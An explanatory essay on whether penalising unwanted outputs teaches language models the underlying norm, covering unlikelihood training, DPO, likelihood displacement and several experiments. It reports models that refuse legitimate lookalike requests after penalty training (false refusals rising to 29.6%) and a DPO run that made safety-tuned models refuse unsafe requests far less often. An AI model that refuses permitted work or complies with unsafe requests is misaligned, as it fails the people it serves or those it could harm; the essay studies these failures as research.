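# Does penalising unwanted outputs teach a language model the rule behind them?

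## What a penalty changes, and how to tell a learned rule from an avoided wording

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary holds more than 50,000 of them. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as answering questions helpfully.

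Much fine-tuning raises the probability of good responses. Developers can also collect responses they do not want, such as insults or made-up facts, and train the model until those responses become improbable. This kind of training signal is called a penalty. It may be a term in the loss (the number that training reduces) or a lower reward than other responses receive. Developers usually have a rule, or norm, in mind, such as "do not invent facts", and the penalised responses are only examples of breaking it.

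It is much less clear what the model learns from those instances. It could learn the rule. It could also learn to avoid a few hundred sentences while still producing close variants of them, or to refuse every question that resembles the ones in the training set. The training loss could fall in all three cases.

### Four ways to lower a probability

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The model gives the response a probability π(y | x) by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. At every position the network outputs one score per token, a logit z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

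p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The probabilities have to add up to one, so whatever one token loses, others gain.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a good response y⁺ and minimises −log π(y⁺ | x) by gradient descent. This computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights a small step of size η in the direction that lowers the loss.

The simplest penalty drops the minus sign. For a bad response y⁻, training minimises

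log π(y⁻ | x)

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used this penalty on a chat model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, and that it doesn't specify what the model should do instead. He and Glass had to mix in ordinary training on good dialogue to keep their model's original quality.

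Unlikelihood training does have a floor. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. For each unwanted token c they added to the usual loss the term

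−log(1 − p_c)

which shrinks to zero as p_c does.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, compare the model with a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this training, and minimise

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

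Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the reference model. The gradient of this loss has two terms, one that raises the probability of the preferred response and a penalty that lowers the probability of the rejected one. Both terms have the same weight, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model favours the preferred response more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

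In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training shifts probability towards higher scores. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked with mathematics problems, where a checker can give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They separated the part of the objective that comes from the wrong answers. For each prompt it amounts to minimising

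Σ π(y⁻ | x), summed over the wrong responses

PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, compare each response's score with a baseline, so a mediocre response can be penalised just because others scored higher.

For a single unwanted token of probability p, all these penalties push the logits in the same direction but with different strengths. Relative to the plain log-probability penalty, the unlikelihood term has strength p/(1 − p) and the wrong-answer term of Zhu and colleagues has strength p, up to constants. At p = 0.5 the differences are small. At p = 0.01 the unlikelihood and wrong-answer penalties almost vanish, while the plain penalty still pushes at full strength on a token the model hardly ever produces. DPO's weight depends on how well the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one, so it can keep pushing down a response that was improbable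 to begin with.

### A list of bad outputs fits many rules

Suppose a developer penalises 500 invented statements, many of them about the dates of buildings. The model could lower its training loss by learning the rule "do not state what you have no basis for", which covers the whole list. It could also lower the loss by learning "do not give years", "avoid the phrase *opened in*" or "decline questions about local history", or by memorising the 500 statements. The developer therefore cannot tell from the loss which of these the model has learned. Which one it learns depends on what the network already represents and which change is easiest for gradient descent to reach.

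He and Glass penalised a list of hostile sentences, many of which contained common words like "you" and "are". Those words were penalised so heavily that they sometimes became improbable in normal text. The rule "avoid the word *you*" fits such a list fairly well, but it poorly describes what makes a sentence hostile. After noticing the problem, He and Glass removed this one wrong rule by hand, exempting a handful of common words from the penalty.

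Demonstrations of good behaviour also fit many rules, but each one gives the model an acceptable response, while a penalty discourages one response without showing what should replace it.

### One penalty step, worked through

A small calculation shows what happens to "everything else". Treat four complete responses as if they were four tokens, each with a logit that training can move independently of the others. Penalise response k with the plain log-probability penalty. From the softmax formula,

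log p_k = z_k − log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The derivative of this with respect to z_j is 1[j=k] − p_j, where 1[j=k] equals 1 when j is the penalised response and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent subtracts η times the derivative, so each logit changes by

η(p_j − 1[j=k])

The penalised logit falls by η(1 − p_k). Every other logit rises by η times its response's current probability, so the logits of the likeliest alternatives rise the most.

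In this example, the question is when a town library opened, and the true answer is 1931. The step size is η = 1, far larger than real training uses. The last column shows the result of repeating the same step twice more.

| Response | Before | Change in logit | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The library opened in 1912" (penalised invention) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
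| "It first opened its doors in 1912" (rewording) | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| "I do not know" | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| "The library opened in 1931" (correct) | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The training suppresses the penalised sentence but does almost nothing to teach the norm. The combined probability of the two inventions starts at 0.80, dips to 0.76 and is back at 0.79 after the third step. The correct answer's logit rises at every step, but its probability ends slightly lower than it began because the rewording's logit rises much faster. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration on the leading alternative the squeezing effect.

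Zhu and colleagues describe the same redistribution as a strength, and it did help with their problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems and updated it only on its wrong answers. Its first-attempt success rate on the test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.6% for PPO, which also learned from the right answers. Before this training, the model could solve 96.9% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts. Correct answers were already among its likely alternatives and could gain the probability that the wrong ones lost. In the library example, the most likely alternative is the same invention in other words, so the redistribution makes that rewording more likely.

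*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a more general case for penalties. It argues that specifying what to avoid is more efficient because errors are discrete and can be listed, while good responses are continuous and depend on context. On this account, as training removes errors, probability shifts to the remaining responses, which are increasingly correct. If the list of errors could be made complete, this would answer the objection that a list fits many rules. Something close to that holds for arithmetic with an automatic checker, which grades every new attempt and so extends the list for as long as the model keeps making mistakes. For invented facts, the premise looks wrong, or even backwards. The library has one true opening year and any number of false ones, each with many phrasings, so no developer will list them all.

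### What the example leaves out

The four logits in the example move independently, unlike those in a real network, where the same weights produce the probabilities of every response to every prompt. A training step that lowers the probability of one response therefore changes others too. Ren and Sutherland break the change in a response's log-probability into three factors. One depends on the model's current probabilities, and another is the push from the loss, which in the library example is p_j − 1[j=k]. The third measures how far the trained response and the observed one depend on the same weights in the same way. When that overlap is large, a penalty on one response lowers the other too. This could reverse the result in the library example, because the penalty on "opened in 1912" might also lower the probability of the rewording, and perhaps of some invented dates for other buildings.

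There is evidence that such spillover happens. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets, using models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They then tracked the probability of responses that never occurred in training, including ChatGPT's rewordings of the preferred and rejected responses. The rewordings of rejected responses lost probability, though more slowly than the rejected responses themselves. Almost everything lost probability in these runs, including the preferred responses (a case of likelihood displacement), so this drop alone is weak evidence of spillover. But the rewordings of rejected responses also lost probability faster than the rewordings of preferred ones, which suggests that the penalty reaches beyond the exact words.

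It is unclear how far a penalty spreads beyond the penalised text, because the rewordings answered prompts from the training set and so stay close to that text in subject and phrasing. In their supervised runs, Ren and Sutherland found that the models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as similar, however much they differed in meaning. If overlap inside the network depends more on style than on content, a penalty on one insult would spread easily to rewordings of it but poorly to a new insult that shares only its hostility.

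The effect of a single training step also doesn't settle the effect of a whole run. Wang and colleagues saved models at intervals and checked whether the part of the loss that lowers the probability of bad responses was moving the model towards the responses it would eventually give. When training consisted only of penalties, it did so throughout. In DPO it did so only late in training, and only on prompts from a different dataset. In PPO and GRPO it mostly moved the model away from those eventual responses and offset the part of the loss that raises good responses. A model's eventual responses need not obey the norm, so these results don't show whether the model learned anything like a rule. They do make it risky to extrapolate from one step, so whether a penalty ends up making other breaches of the norm more or less likely has to be tested.

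### Four tests

An experiment to answer this question has to cover more than the training examples. Four measurements, each made before and after training, would answer most of it.

The first test is whether the model still tends to produce the penalised output on its original prompt. It passes if "The library opened in 1912" has become improbable. A pass shows only that the training took effect, since a lookup table of forbidden sentences would also pass. A failure means that the penalty was too weak or missed its target, in which case the other results provide little evidence about what models learn from penalties.

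A rewording, such as "It first opened its doors in 1912", breaks the norm in nearly the same words. A model that fails on it has learned to avoid a string of tokens, which is the outcome in the table above. A model that passes has learned something wider, though possibly not much wider, since the rule "Never connect this library with 1912" would be enough to pass.

A new breach violates the same rule as the penalised outputs, but with different content and wording. For example, the model makes up an engineer when asked who designed a bridge. A model that fails on new breaches has not learned the rule against inventing facts. If it passes on rewordings but fails on new breaches, it has probably learned to avoid only a topic or a family of phrases. New breaches are hard to write. Test items made by lightly editing the training items are still rewordings, even if the test set is labelled as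 new.

Passing on new breaches is still not enough, because a model that answers "I do not know" to everything never invents anything. Lookalike requests test for this problem. They are legitimate requests that share words or a topic with those used in training. For example, a user might supply a newspaper article that gives the opening date of the library and ask for the date, or ask for a short story that begins with a library opening in 1912. Refusing such a request is a false refusal, and a model that starts doing this after training has learned to avoid a subject. Success on lookalike requests counts only if new breaches also drop, since a model that never had the training would usually handle these requests too.

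A model that passes on all four has behaved as if it had learned the norm, at least for the breaches that were tested. In practice, results tend to be rates, and a fall in new breaches from 30% to 15% is neither a pass nor a failure. It also matters whether the experimenters measured probabilities or the text the model wrote, because a response can lose a third of its probability and still be the most likely one. A model that always picks its most likely response would then give the same response as before.

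### Penalties, imitation and labelled text

Developers often train models away from bad behaviour by supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, with no penalty on any particular bad output. In the same toy calculation, this means taking one step, again with η = 1, that raises the probability of "I do not know" instead of penalising the invented date. The four probabilities become 0.33 for the original invention, 0.24 for its rewording, 0.38 for "I do not know" and 0.05 for the correct answer. Both inventions become less likely without anyone having to label either as bad, and their total probability drops from 0.80 to 0.57, compared with 0.76 after one penalty step.

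So imitation can do well on rewordings, and perhaps on new breaches, because it makes the model more likely to decline in general, which requires no rule about invention. The harm would probably appear on lookalike requests, which the model may decline when it should answer. He and Glass distinguish asking a model to "do the right thing" from training it to "not do the wrong thing". DPO does both whenever the preferred response in a pair is a refusal. Experimenters can't credit the penalty for a good result from such pairs unless they also run the training with one half removed.

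Training on text labelled as bad differs from penalising it. If a developer puts the tag "insult" in front of a thousand insults and fine-tunes on them in the ordinary way, the insults become more probable after the tag. The model may get better at telling insults from other remarks, but nothing in the loss lowers their probability. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) describes a model with a "negative head", a component trained on wrong answers with the ordinary likelihood objective. This component came to assign considerably higher probability to plausible wrong answers to unseen questions. It works against wrong answers only because the full system subtracts its log-probabilities when choosing a response.

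A borderline case shows where to draw the line. *NFT* (2025) trains on wrong answers to mathematics problems by maximum likelihood, which sounds like imitating mistakes. The likelihood, however, belongs to an "implicit negative policy" that the method computes from the model under training. Suppose the old model gets a question right a fraction r of the time. Its answers are then a mixture of a right-answer distribution π⁺ and a wrong-answer distribution π⁻:

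π_old = r π⁺ + (1 − r) π⁻

With π_old and r fixed, if training raises the probability of a mistake under π⁻, it must lower the probability of that mistake under π⁺, the model that the developers keep. Training therefore penalises the mistake, even though the loss is an ordinary likelihood.

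## A dialogue model penalised for insults

He and Glass ran an early direct test of the question on chat models that are tiny by today's standards. Each model was a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time while updating an internal state, and had a single hidden layer of 600 units. They trained one model on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, one on transcribed telephone calls (the Switchboard corpus) and one on film subtitles (OpenSubtitles).

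These models almost never produced an insult when they always chose the most probable next word, so the experiment dealt with sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. A hostile sentence counted as a "hit" if some input made it at least as probable, per word, as the real replies in the test data were on average. For Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, every word had to meet this threshold. Few sentences did so on Switchboard, so He and Glass applied the threshold there to the average over the sentence's words.

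For each sentence on a list of bad outputs, He and Glass searched for an input that would elicit it. If they found one, they took one training step that lowered the sentence's log-probability after that input, then one step of ordinary training on an exchange from the normal data. They repeated both steps until the input no longer elicited the sentence. They went through the list 20 times, searching for new inputs each time.

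The ordinary step protected the model's original quality, since the penalty alone does nothing to preserve harmless sentences that begin with "you are". For the Ubuntu model, giving the ordinary step a tenth of the penalty's weight was enough, while the other two models used equal weights. The stopping rule probably also helped, since it ended the penalty once an insult had become less likely than a typical reply.

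### Five hundred sentences and their neighbours

He and Glass wrote 500 hostile sentences to penalise and another 500 similar ones to test whether the effect carried over. In two further runs, they extended the penalised list with 500 or 2,000 paraphrases, which a separate model generated from the original sentences. The table gives the share of each list that counted as hits.

| Dataset | List | Before | 500 sentences penalised | With 500 paraphrases | With 2,000 paraphrases |
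|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | Penalised | 16.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Ubuntu | Unseen | 12.6% | 2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Switchboard | Penalised | 27.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Switchboard | Unseen | 27.6% | 13.4% | 5% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | Penalised | 40.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| OpenSubtitles | Unseen | 36.6% | 12.2% | 7% | 6% |

(In the last two columns the penalised list seems to include the paraphrases, since 0.04% is one sentence in 2,500.)

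Switchboard allows the cleanest comparison, because its two lists started at almost the same hit rate. The penalty removed 86% of the hits on the sentences it was applied to, but only about half of those on the unseen list. Hits on the unseen list fell by 84% on Ubuntu and by two thirds on OpenSubtitles. It is hard to say why they fell least on Switchboard, which had both the smallest training set and a different criterion for a hit. OpenSubtitles started with a high hit rate because film dialogue is full of hostile lines. The ordinary training step must therefore sometimes have raised the probability of the kind of sentence that the penalty had just made less likely.

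He and Glass conclude that negative training generalises. How far it does depends on how much the unseen insults differed from the penalised ones, and the examples they print are only rewordings. "You are broken" was penalised and "are you broken" was unseen, and likewise "you are stupid" and "you are so stupid", and "you shut up" and "can you shut up". A model could pass on all of these by making key words such as "stupid" and "shut up" improbable, without any notion of civility. An insult such as "your mother must be ashamed of you" would be a new breach, because it is just as rude but has none of the same key words.

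The gain from adding paraphrases doesn't show whether the model learned a rule, either. Including "You're stupid" and "shut your mouth" means fewer close variants of the original sentences are left to test, so the unseen hit rate would fall even if the model had only learned a longer list of wordings.

### Which words took the penalty

Penalising a whole sentence also makes its harmless words less likely, so words like "you" sometimes became improbable in normal text. The problem was worst when the ordinary training step had a small weight. The only exemptions from the penalty were "you", "I", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the marker that ends a sentence, so in "I hate you" only "hate" was penalised.

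This fix can exempt the word that makes a sentence an insult. He and Glass introduce their method by comparing it to parents teaching a child that "I hate bananas" is fine but saying "I hate you" to someone is impolite. In "I hate you", the fix penalises "hate" but not "you". Both sentences begin with "I hate", so only the preceding conversation and the ordinary training step can teach the model to keep "I hate bananas".

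In an appendix, He and Glass compare the probability of each word in hostile sentences before and after training, using the OpenSubtitles model and the unseen list. Training made almost every word less probable, especially without the exemption. They would have preferred a drop only at the key words, such as "take my revenge" in "I shall take my revenge", and they leave open whether this training can teach a model "manners". Their doubt seems justified, because a drop across nearly the whole sentence looks more like avoidance of familiar strings than recognition of what makes them rude.

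Once the exemption was in place, the model got only a little worse at predicting normal text. He and Glass measured this by perplexity, which falls as a model gives more probability to the words of a text. After training on the 500 sentences, perplexity rose from 59.5 to 60.4 on Ubuntu and hardly moved on Switchboard. On OpenSubtitles it rose from 70.8 to 77.9, but it ended below its starting value in the run with 500 paraphrases, so there is no clear trend. These figures cover normal dialogue in general, so they are weak evidence about lookalike requests. An Ubuntu helper has to be able to write "you have a broken package", but He and Glass give no separate results for such sentences.

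Researchers are still working out which words to penalise in unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) lowers the probability of harmful outputs using only bad examples, and argues that large models have enough capacity to tolerate this blunt method. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), however, argues that only certain words in a text need suppressing and that penalising the rest can damage general ability. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight the penalty by the model's uncertainty at each position, because function words such as "the" are usually easy to predict.

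Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, learn the weights during training. With the plain log-probability penalty, their objective has the form

ordinary loss on text to keep + Σ z_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the t-th token of the text to forget, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and z_t is a weight between 0 and 1. A token deserves a high weight if the model can suppress it without getting worse on the text to keep. In these terms, the exemption by He and Glass sets z_t to 0 for seven tokens wherever they occur. A learned weight depends on the model's internal state at that position, so it could in principle treat "you" after "I hate" differently from "you" elsewhere. Yüce and colleagues tested their method on removing facts about real and fictitious people, though, and insults may be harder to isolate.

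### What replaced the stock replies

He and Glass also penalised replies for being too common. On Switchboard, one stock reply made up 37.4% of the untreated model's output. When they penalised any reply that made up more than 1% of recent output, the share of the most common reply fell to 9.8%, about the same as in the human conversations.

Some of the new replies were no more informative than the old ones. "I think that's a good idea" became "I think I would agree with that", an empty rewording much like the one in the library example. The model had answered a remark about long-haired cats with "I don't know" and now answered it with "I've been in a very very good shape". Human raters still preferred the new replies on Switchboard, by 36.4% to 18.3% with the rest tied. He and Glass acknowledge that more variety does not always mean more information, and that some replies were unrelated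 to the input.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, repeated this training on Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In the samples they print, the penalised model opens with a short stock phrase such as "I see" or "That's fine" and then runs on into nonsense. The penalty targeted exact repetition, and the nonsense makes each reply unique, so it no longer counts as frequent. Raters found replies from the researchers' own competing method more fluent in 91.3% of comparisons and less fluent in 0.7%. The size of this gap calls for some caution, because the researchers were evaluating their own method and the penalised model did better on automatic measures with a different way of choosing words.

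### Contradictions

Speakers should not contradict what they said earlier, a norm that no list of words can capture. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) tried to teach it to a Transformer first trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. They used Dialogue NLI, a collection of utterance pairs labelled by whether the second utterance follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. They applied the unlikelihood penalty to about 110,000 contradictory pairs and trained in the ordinary way on the others.

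The test used pairs the model had not seen and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the acceptable reply than to the contradictory one. Before this training, it preferred a neutral reply to a contradiction 18% of the time, probably because contradictions tend to reuse the words of the earlier sentence. Afterwards it did so 78% of the time. For replies that followed naturally from the first utterance, the figure rose from 72% to 96%. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the preference for neutral replies rose from 36.8% to 69.8%.

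Their paired examples are more convincing than the averages:

| The speaker has said | Reply | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not like running though" | "I love running" | 25.5 | 226.9 |
| "I do not like running though" | "I despise running" | 29.9 | 9.4 |
| "I do like running though" | "I love running" | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| "I do like running though" | "I despise running" | 42.8 | 247.1 |

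The same sentence becomes much less probable in one context and much more probable in the other. A model that had only learned to avoid certain wordings could not do this. The examples therefore include a kind of lookalike test, which the insult experiment lacked, and the model passes. This is probably because the training data contained acceptable replies very similar to the bad ones, so avoiding a phrase everywhere would have made the model worse at producing the acceptable replies. It is less certain how much the penalty contributed, since Li and colleagues do not report a run with only the ordinary half of the training.

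The test pairs also came from the same collection as the training pairs, with labels derived from a fixed scheme of relations. Contradictions outside that scheme may be harder. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) introduced DECODE, a set of contradictory dialogues, and found that contradiction detectors trained on it did much better than those trained on existing data of this type. This suggests that the older collections missed many kinds of contradiction, although the result concerns detecting contradictions rather than avoiding them.

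*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) penalised contradictions from DECODE itself, and measured what a 400-million-parameter model wrote instead of how it ranked given replies. Its method compares each bad token with another token to which the model already gives a high probability, and trains the model to score the bad one lower. The model then writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and training starts again with those replies added to the data. A classifier judged 79.3% of the untreated model's replies coherent, compared with 92.3% after unlikelihood training and 96.5% after CRINGE training.

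Adolphs and colleagues ran the same comparison on hostile prompts, where the share of safe replies was 59.4% for the untreated model, 86.7% with unlikelihood and 99.9% with the new method. The last figure is biased upward because the classifier that labelled the new training examples also scored the test, although a different toxicity scorer showed the same trend. In the paper's three sample exchanges, the model answers every hostile remark with some version of "I'm sorry", so it may have learned a stock reply to hostility. Its quality on ordinary conversation did not drop, so it apparently used the stock reply only where it was useful.

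More recent work on consistency applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained with PPO stayed consistent with an assigned character for up to 60 utterances, while models trained by imitation tended to drift from it.

### Larger models carry a penalty further

The recurrent networks of 2019 were trained on little text beyond their own dialogue corpus, so they may have had no general representation of hostility for a penalty to act on. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reports a different result for models with broad pre-training. The study trained models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English texts and tested them in 17 languages. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters,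 the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama3-8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

Toxicity also fell in Arabic and Korean, which avoiding English wordings can't explain. The researchers traced the drop to units in the network that respond to toxic prompts in many languages and that became less active after training. In mGPT the effect was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech, possibly because the model represents these languages less like English. The text also became less fluent. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses examples of preferred outputs as well as penalising rejected ones, so the drop can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

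Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, come closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. They trained one version of each model to imitate refusals to 100 harmful questions, and another to imitate the refusals while also penalising a harmful answer to each question. Both versions also trained on 1,000 ordinary dialogues. On 100 different harmful questions, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers 67% of the time after training on the ordinary dialogues alone, 34% with imitation added and 1% with the penalty added as well. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 25%, 17% and 0%. The reduction therefore extended to harmful questions outside the training set, a kind of transfer that He and Glass did not show.

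Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to features common to harmful answers, including shared steps, similar internal representations and eager opening phrases. A model that avoids those features can still misjudge harmless requests. On 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, Mistral's false refusal rate rose from 2.8% to 5.6% with imitation and to 7.2% with the penalty. Llama's rose from 4.0% to 4.4% with imitation and to 29.6% with the penalty.

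## Preference pairs and where the lost probability goes

The main weakness of a bare penalty is that it doesn't supply a response to replace the bad one. A preference pair does, but DPO often makes that preferred response less likely too. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred response starts at a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one at −12, and training moves them to −15 and −25. The gap has grown from 2 to 10 and the loss has fallen, but the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than it was.

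Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probability that both responses lose has to go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those are about as good as the preferred response, but they call it catastrophic if the other responses are much worse.

### One prompt and one token

They looked for the effect in a very simple setting. Each prompt gave a statement about whether the end justifies the means and asked whether the model would say it. The answer was a single token, such as "Yes" or "Never". After supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 of these prompts, they ran 100 DPO steps on just one prompt. They made ten such runs for each pair of tokens, with randomly chosen prompts, and kept only those in which the loss fell at every step. They used open models with one, two and eight billion parameters.

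| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Largest fall of the preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" | "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" | "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" | "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" | "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none of note |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The opposite answers gained probability when the two tokens in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

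Displacement can occur without any of the causes that earlier researchers proposed: too little model capacity, interactions between many training examples, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. It occurred in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt, and in models that skipped supervised fine-tuning.

The rise of "Yes" looks less alarming over a whole run, though. The table gives the largest falls between any two steps, while the paper's step-by-step figures show how the runs ended. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained probability by step 5 in all eight usable runs, by 0.40 on average. By step 25 the tokens for "no" and "No" with a leading space had gained 0.90 and 0.09, which leaves almost nothing for "Yes". The model had returned to the right answer, spelled slightly differently. In Gemma-2B the preferred "No" ended far above where it started, and "yes"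 or "Yeah" was among the three biggest gainers at step 5 in at most three of ten runs. Without the supervised round, OLMo-1B did not drift towards "Yes", although Gemma-2B still did. So training can pass through a stage where the model gives the opposite answer, and whether this matters depends on when the developer stops.

### Why "Yes" can gain from a penalty on "Never"

The explanation lies in the last stage of the network. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, called the hidden embedding. Every token i in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, w_i, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

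z_i = w_i · h

A DPO step on a preference pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction w₊ − w₋, where w₊ and w₋ are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. The logit of any other token i, with unembedding w_i, therefore changes in proportion to w_i · (w₊ − w₋), apart from a shift that all the other tokens share.

In this example, each token has two numbers, the first for how strongly it negates and the second for how plain it is. "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (3, −1). Both negate, but "Never" does so more strongly, so the difference (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2) points away from negation. Moving h from (0.5, 1) by half that difference gives (0, 2).

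| Token | Unembedding | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (3, −1) | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" | (−2, 1) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The model now prefers "No" to "Never" by a much wider margin, so the loss has improved, but "Yes" has become as likely as "No". The penalty on "Never" pushed the model away from what "Never" and "No" have in common.

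Training also changes the unembeddings, which helps the preferred token. If the unembeddings take a step of the same size in the example, "No" loses almost nothing and ends at 0.73, but "Yes" still nearly triples, to 0.27. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting, the preferred token cannot lose probability if training changes the unembeddings but not the hidden embedding.

They also measured the unembeddings of the real models. For every pair they tried, most of the difference w₊ − w₋ was at right angles to w₊. A step in that direction does little to promote the preferred token and can promote tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning. Their mathematics describes only a single instant of training and assumes training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, whereas in a real network the same weights produce all of them.

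### A similarity score for pairs

In a longer response there is a hidden embedding at every position. Here the preferred response tends to fall further the more its hidden embeddings align with those of the rejected response. The exact expression weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that on average more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, so they set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

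CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

Because the score uses sums, a long rejected response can raise it without being more similar to the preferred one. A second version corrects for this by dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second term by the square of the preferred response's length. In the following example, the preferred response is a two-token refusal with S⁺ = (3, 1).

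| Rejected response | S⁻ | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another refusal, 2 tokens | (4, 1) | 13 − 10 = 3 | 3.25 − 2.5 = 0.75 |
| A harmful answer, 2 tokens | (1, 3) | 6 − 10 = −4 | 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 |
| A harmful answer of the same kind, 4 tokens | (2, 6) | 12 − 10 = 2 | 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 |

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They then ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost it in the higher-scoring ones, and the losses grew with the score without exception. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

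Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, and neither did the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings. The edit distance result suggests that developers can't find the pairs that cause displacement by looking for similar wording. However, the uncorrected CHES score partly tracks length. Its highest-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one, so the ranking test alone doesn't separate the effect of similar content from that of length.

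### Training a model to refuse made it comply

The same thing can happen with a norm that developers care about. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They used 435 unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, about 370 for training and the rest for testing. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and when both responses were of the same type, a separate reward model picked the better one.

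After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on the test requests were similar. These rates were measured on text the models generated, so the probabilities changed enough to alter the models' behaviour. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness as such.

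The makeup of the pairs explains much of the result. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so in at least 260 or so of the 370 training pairs the penalty fell on a refusal, which is the behaviour the norm calls for. The reward model's preference for one refusal over another also doesn't show whether to refuse. Because most of the penalised responses were not breaches, the experiment is a poor test of what a model learns from penalised breaches. The set-up is still realistic, because a developer who trains a fairly safe model further on its own responses will get many such pairs unless something removes them.

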